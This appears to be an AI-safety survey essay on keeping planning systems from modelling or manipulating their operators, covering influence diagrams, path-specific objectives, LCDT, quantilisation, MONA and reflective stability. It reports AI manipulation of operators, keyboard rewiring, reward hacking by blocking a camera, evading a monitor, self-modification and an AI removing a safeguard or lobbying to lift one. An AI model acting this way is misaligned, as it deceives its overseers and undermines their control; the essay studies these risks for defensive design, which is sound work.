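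It is also unclear whether a system kept ignorant of people could compete in science. In 2021 Shah pointed to AlphaFold as proof that AI could sometimes do excellent science without modelling humans, but he bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without human examples. Such a system would have to discover, through something like evolution, how to reason, and learning from humans seemed much easier.

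Mathematics is about as far from human affairs as a subject can be, and a computer can check many proofs, yet one system that does it well was trained on a great deal of text about people. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. Gemini is a general language model that learned from human text.

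A mathematical system may not need human text. The original AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and AlphaGo Zero later beat it without training on any. A mathematical system might make the same transition if it could set its own problems and have a computer check its proofs. But Go has a fixed aim, while in mathematics someone also has to decide which theorems are worth proving. Developers would have to give the system criteria for this in advance or choose the problems themselves.

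For now, a company that stopped training on human text would lose the method behind the most capable systems. Christiano doubts that anyone would accept a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety, and that doubt applies even more strongly here than to a whitelist. A whitelisted planner would model its operator somewhat less accurately, but one trained without human text might not understand a request in English.

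Garrabrant thought the approach was worth pursuing even if it was unlikely to succeed. Success required three claims to be true: that AI can do powerful scientific work without modelling people, that such AI is substantially safer, and that its work would be enough to get the world through the dangerous period. If these had independent chances of 50%, 50% and 10%, the plan would have a 2.5% chance of working. Garrabrant gave no such figures, but thought the combined probability was high enough for the approach to deserve a lot of attention, particularly since so few people were working on it. In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant had found that almost all practical research on safe AI assumed human models.

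Shah thought the plan slightly less likely to work on all three counts, and put the chances of approaches that learn from human oversight more than a hundred times higher. Given those odds, it makes sense to put nearly all the effort into better oversight. Garrabrant thought no approach was likely to work, and expected the two kinds to fail in different ways. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may think in ways nobody can follow, while one that learns from people may manipulate them without anyone being able to tell. Garrabrant wanted researchers to investigate both, because neither risk was understood well enough to say which was worse.

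## Can a system be built that has no reason to get round the ban?

Training a planner without human data, or limiting it to a list of permitted models, doesn't remove its motive for getting round the ban. It would still score higher if it could predict its operator, so it would benefit from finding any gap in the restriction. Christiano had dismissed patching a maximiser with penalties, and thought designers should start with the motive instead. Christiano argued that people who can't define exactly what they want have to build a system that doesn't maximise any exactly defined quantity.

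Christiano's preferred alternative was an approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky replied that such designs would end up maximising something too. Christiano's description supports this, since finding the highest-rated of millions of actions is a search for a maximum. An approval-directed agent also has to predict its overseer's judgement, so it could hardly obey a ban on modelling human minds.

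The formula for scoring actions also supports Christiano's objection to the behaviourist genie on Arbital, that a system which is safe only while it ignores people has a deeper flaw. A planner that knows its operator well uses the same formula as one that doesn't, but has more accurate values for P(r | a). The formula favours whatever wins approval in both cases, and ignorance only makes it harder to find the report that wins approval by leaving out a fault. Ignorance may still be useful if nobody can fix the goal in time, but it would be better to give the system a goal under which knowing the operator does no harm.

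### Drawing the motive

Designers can check a goal with a causal influence diagram, which shows a decision, the things it affects and the payoff. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw decisions as squares, payoffs as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. For the freight planner, the main solid arrows are:

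earlier mood → operator's state → keystroke → payoff

plan → operator's state

plan → payoff

The plan affects the payoff directly, because fuel costs money, and indirectly, because the operator reads the plan and then types something.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives tests that require only the arrows:

| Could the planner gain by... | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| observing a variable before it decides? | The plan doesn't affect the variable, which still carries information about the payoff once the planner has taken account of its plan and everything else it observes | The operator's earlier mood |
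| setting a variable directly, if it could? | A chain of arrows leads from the variable to the payoff, ignoring any useless observations | The weather on the roads |
| influencing a variable through its plan? | A chain of arrows leads from the plan to the variable and on to the payoff | The operator's state |

The planner would gain from dry roads but can't produce them, so the weather fails the last test. The operator's state passes because the planner can affect it, which may give the planner a reason to steer the operator.

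Renaming the variables makes no difference. If the planner's model has "condition of the keyboard process" in place of "operator's state", the arrows and the results are the same. If the designers leave the variable out and draw an arrow straight from the plan to the keystroke, the chain still reaches the payoff, but the designers can no longer see from the model that it runs through a person.

Deleting the arrow from the plan to the operator's state does change the result, because no path then leads from the plan through the operator to the payoff. The planner has no incentive to influence the operator, however that influence is described, though it can still gain from knowing the operator's earlier mood. A ban on mind-models is meant to prevent both prediction and steering, but the diagram shows that designers could remove the motive for steering without removing the motive for prediction.

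Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but never that one is present, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another. For example, if the operator approved everything, the planner would have nothing to gain, even with all the arrows in place. This suits designers, who want proof of absence. If the diagram is right, the proof holds however capable the system is, whereas a detector for mind-models may stop working as systems improve.

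### Giving no credit for influence

Designers can't stop operators from reacting to plans, but they can have the planner score plans as if operators didn't react. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train a system to maximise only the part of its effect on reward that doesn't pass through a "delicate" part of the world. They call something delicate if it is hard to specify a good goal for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs might be an example.

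In the simplest case, where the operator's response is the delicate part, the planner's score changes from V(a) to

V′(a) = Σᵣ P(r | ā) · U(a, r)

where *ā* is a default action, such as sending no message. The planner predicts how the operator would respond to the default, then scores every action as if that response were going to follow.

After one rejection from the two-state operator, an ordinary planner sends the reassuring message, because it raises the probability of approval from 0.332 to 0.616 and lowers the score by only 0.1. With the new objective, the message scores 0.332 − 0.1 = 0.232, so the planner stays silent. The more persuasive false message also scores 0.232. The planner still predicts that approval is unlikely, and can choose a fallback that doesn't need approval.

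Farquhar, Carey and Everitt demonstrate the idea with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent trained with a path-specific objective scores its moves as if the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. When the researchers gave this agent a 10% chance of moving at random at each step, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path. The agent has no incentive to change the delicate state, which here is the person's position, but it can still use a change that has already happened.

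It matters which arrow the designers cut. The freight planner described earlier chooses between a fast schedule, which the operator usually approves on lenient days and rejects on strict ones, and a cautious schedule, which the operator always approves. If the designers cut all influence from the plan to the keystroke and make the cautious schedule the default, the planner treats approval as certain whatever it proposes. It therefore proposes the fast schedule every day and averages 50 points, when the cautious one would have earned 60.

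If they instead cut only the planner's influence on the operator's mood, the planner can still use the fact that strict operators reject fast schedules. It keeps the average of 75 points it could earn by predicting the operator and loses only the further 15 from making the operator lenient.

The first cut is easy to locate because a keystroke is a physical event. The second requires a variable for the operator's mood. If the planner forecasts only keystrokes, the designers have to work out how much of a report's effect on that forecast comes from the merits of the schedule and how much from a change in mood. They then face the problem of recognising a mind-model again. It may be easier here because they no longer forbid such models and can supply a variable for mood themselves.

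### What the designers need to know first

According to Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, designers have to draw the right diagram, though it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables. They also say designers have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical question, and observe the delicate part at least in part, which is hard for beliefs. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't reveal how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate part, so designers also need a simulation or further assumptions.

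They also need to predict what the delicate part would do by default. They can simulate its behaviour under a policy they trust, assume a rule for how it changes by itself, or hold it at its current value. Simulating how an operator's trust develops over a month might require a detailed model of the operator's mind, which would again raise Yudkowsky's worry that such models could suffer. Holding the operator's mood constant avoids this, but the planner will make mistakes whenever the mood changes for other reasons.

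Even a correct cut removes only the incentive to influence the operator, so the planner may still influence them by accident. Suppose it must send either a full progress report or a shorter one that leaves out a fault. It gets no credit for the operator's reaction, so it has no reason either to deceive or to inform them. If the shorter report takes slightly less computing time, the planner sends that one.

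Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found accidental influence of this kind in a simulated recommender system. They treated users' preferences as delicate, and assumed that users become more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. The ordinary system gradually made its users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only for things that are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. The researchers know of no general way to prove that something is stable.

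Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raise a harder case in *Counterfactual control incentives*, in which the delicate variable is statistically related to the payoff. A system can then learn to act as if it were manipulating that variable, even though its objective does not reward it for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the articles they find most interesting. A recommender that looks for interesting articles would radicalise this user without gaining anything from the change in their views.

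### A cut that depends on a label

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a similar cut that applies to everyone. When an LCDT agent chooses an action, it assumes the action won't affect the decisions of any other agent or its own later decisions. It can still learn an accurate model of how people respond, because the cut applies only when it chooses an action. The cut removes the incentive to deceive in the proposal's test problems, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to ask a person to open a door, since it expects the request to have no effect. If a human rates its answers, the agent is indifferent between a right answer and a wrong one. LCDT's supporters therefore suggest using it mainly to simulate other systems.

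In a comment, Koen Holtman linked the proposal to causal influence diagrams and suggested a more practical use. If a sensor supplies the reward and the people nearby are only bystanders, LCDT could reduce the agent's incentive to manipulate them without making it useless. A freight planner rewarded for delivery times could work this way, as long as it didn't have to persuade anyone.

LCDT's protection depends on the model labelling people as agents. According to the proposal itself, LCDT permits deception if the system models a human as a mechanism with no single component that counts as an agent. For example, the system might model the human as "the process that produces keyboard input". An LCDT planner using that model can calculate how a reassuring message changes the next key press, because LCDT only makes it ignore its effects on agents.

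Training could also push the planner towards this description. A planner that labels its operator as an agent never sends the message, while one that models the operator as a keyboard process does. If designers reward actual deliveries, the second planner earns more, so training favours the version with fewer agents in its model. To avoid this, the designers would have to train the planner on a score that also gives no credit for influencing the operator.

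Protecting the operator's mind also leaves the operator channel exposed. A planner that treats the next key press as fixed could still rewire the keyboard so that "reject" registers as "approve". In the diagram, this influence runs from the plan through the wiring to the payoff, without passing through the operator's state. The designers would have to treat the wiring and the software that records the decision as delicate too.

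### Searching less and looking less far ahead

If designers can't remove the motive completely, they can make the planner pursue it less thoroughly. When the emergency AI in Yudkowsky's story has had to learn its model of a problem, it accepts the first adequate solution instead of looking for the best one, and each search has a limit, such as ten candidates or five minutes. Suppose one draft report in 1,000 would manipulate the operator very effectively. A planner that compares ten drafts has about a 1% chance of finding such a report, while a planner that compares 10,000 is almost certain to.

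Jessica Taylor's 2015 proposal, quantilisation, gives a similar guarantee. The planner starts from options that a trusted source might produce, such as reports by ordinary dispatchers, and chooses at random from the best-scoring share *q*. Any kind of harm is then at most 1/*q* times as likely as under the trusted source. If one ordinary report in 10,000 is seriously misleading, a maximiser might choose a misleading report every time, but a planner that chooses from the top 1% will do so at most one time in 100.

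Limits on a planner's search work less well for models than for actions. A planner that accepts the first adequate model of its operator will stop at a table of approval rates if it tries that first. But if it learned from human writing, the first adequate model may well be a detailed mind-model it already has. Limiting the planner's search also doesn't limit the training process that shaped it, which may have compared a vast number of alternatives.

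Shortening the planner's horizon removes the gain from manipulation that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow. MONA gives credit only for

immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

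In one test of MONA, an agent had to push a single block into a hole in view of a camera. It could cheat by blocking the camera with one block and then scoring with more than one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released results that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. In another test, ordinary training, but not MONA, taught a language model to use a fact that its instructions ruled out and to do so without alerting a monitor.

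Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use the same kind of diagram to show that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but not the incentive to influence the current approval. A MONA planner would therefore have no reason to send honest reports for months to build trust that it could later exploit. It would still gain from a single report that makes a bad plan look good. Such reports are the main worry about relying on an operator's approval, so MONA needs an overseer who can usually see through them.

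The overseer also mustn't judge actions by their results. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the system returned to using the forbidden fact. An overseer who judges by foresight alone will reject good ideas they don't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert players. They expect some loss of performance and don't recommend MONA for present systems.

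Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera test with one that had learned to judge actions from examples. The agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, since the longest run had 3,072 steps and the original experiment had about a million. It's too early to tell how much a realistic overseer would reduce the agent's ability.

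### Would the system keep the restriction?

A planner that can rewrite its own code or build a successor may not keep the goal or the models that its designers gave it. A restriction is reflectively stable if such a system would choose to keep it. At the end of 2015, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to make an epistemic exclusion reflectively stable. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an agent persist over time, and warns that a system might remove a safeguard by influencing people as well as by editing itself. For example, a freight planner could keep sending the company figures on how much the ban adds to the cost of each delivery until the company lifts the ban.

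Whether a restriction lasts depends partly on whether it is part of the system's goal or its beliefs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2016 result by Everitt and three colleagues, who found that self-modification is harmless if a system judges possible futures by its current goal. Self-modification is dangerous if the system judges each future by the goal it would have then, because it could give itself a goal that is easier to satisfy.

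A path-specific objective is part of a planner's goal. Suppose the planner considers replacing itself with a version that sends reassuring messages. Its current objective subtracts 0.1 for each message and counts no benefit from it, so the replacement looks worse and the planner has a reason to reject it.

An epistemic exclusion doesn't have this protection. The planner's goal is still to deliver freight, and a better model of the operator would help it do that. A planner that must assume a constant approval rate might not foresee the gain, because in its model past key presses carry no information about the next one. But it could discover its mistake by checking its approval forecasts, which would be much too high after two rejections in a row.

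Designers could describe LCDT's cut as either a false belief that people never react or a goal that gives no credit for influencing them. A capable system would have the same reason to correct the false belief as any other error, but the goal isn't an error. An LCDT agent also ignores its effect on its own later decisions, so it has no reason either to modify itself or to avoid doing so, and a trivial advantage could lead it to modify itself. In a variant that looks past one later decision, the agent modified itself in all but one of the test problems that allowed it.

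Good goals may even give a system a reason to remove an exclusion. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an AI that removes a block on thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI has one limited task and is benevolent towards humanity. It reads *True Names*, a Vernor Vinge story in which hackers pursue a criminal whose delayed messages suggest that he may not be on Earth. The AI sees a resemblance to its own situation, since it can't take for granted that its apparent creators are who they seem to be.

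The AI's creators most likely added the block to protect it. But a hostile superintelligence impersonating humanity would want the same block, so the AI feels obliged to rule out that possibility. The essay concludes that designers should make the AI able to resist such attacks instead of stopping it from thinking about them, but acknowledges that it has no method for doing this.

The essay concedes that there are obvious objections to generalising from its one scenario. The scenario shows that good values don't guarantee that an AI will keep an exclusion, but not how often an AI would remove one. The AI has to notice the exclusion, be able to remove it, and decide that removal is the cautious choice. The last step is doubtful, because a hostile superintelligence might have planted the AI's suspicion. If the exclusion was protective, removing it exposes the AI to the attack it was meant to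 prevent. The AI could also stop and ask for help, though it would then have to trust the people it suspects.

For a ban on modelling operators, the comparable danger is theft. Someone who stole a freight planner might want it to be unable to understand its operators, so that it wouldn't notice they had changed. A planner that valued its rightful owners could therefore have a reason to study whoever was giving it instructions. Designers can reduce that reason by giving the planner another way to check who is instructing it. For example, a cryptographic signature on each instruction identifies the holder of a secret key, so the planner doesn't need to model what that person thinks.
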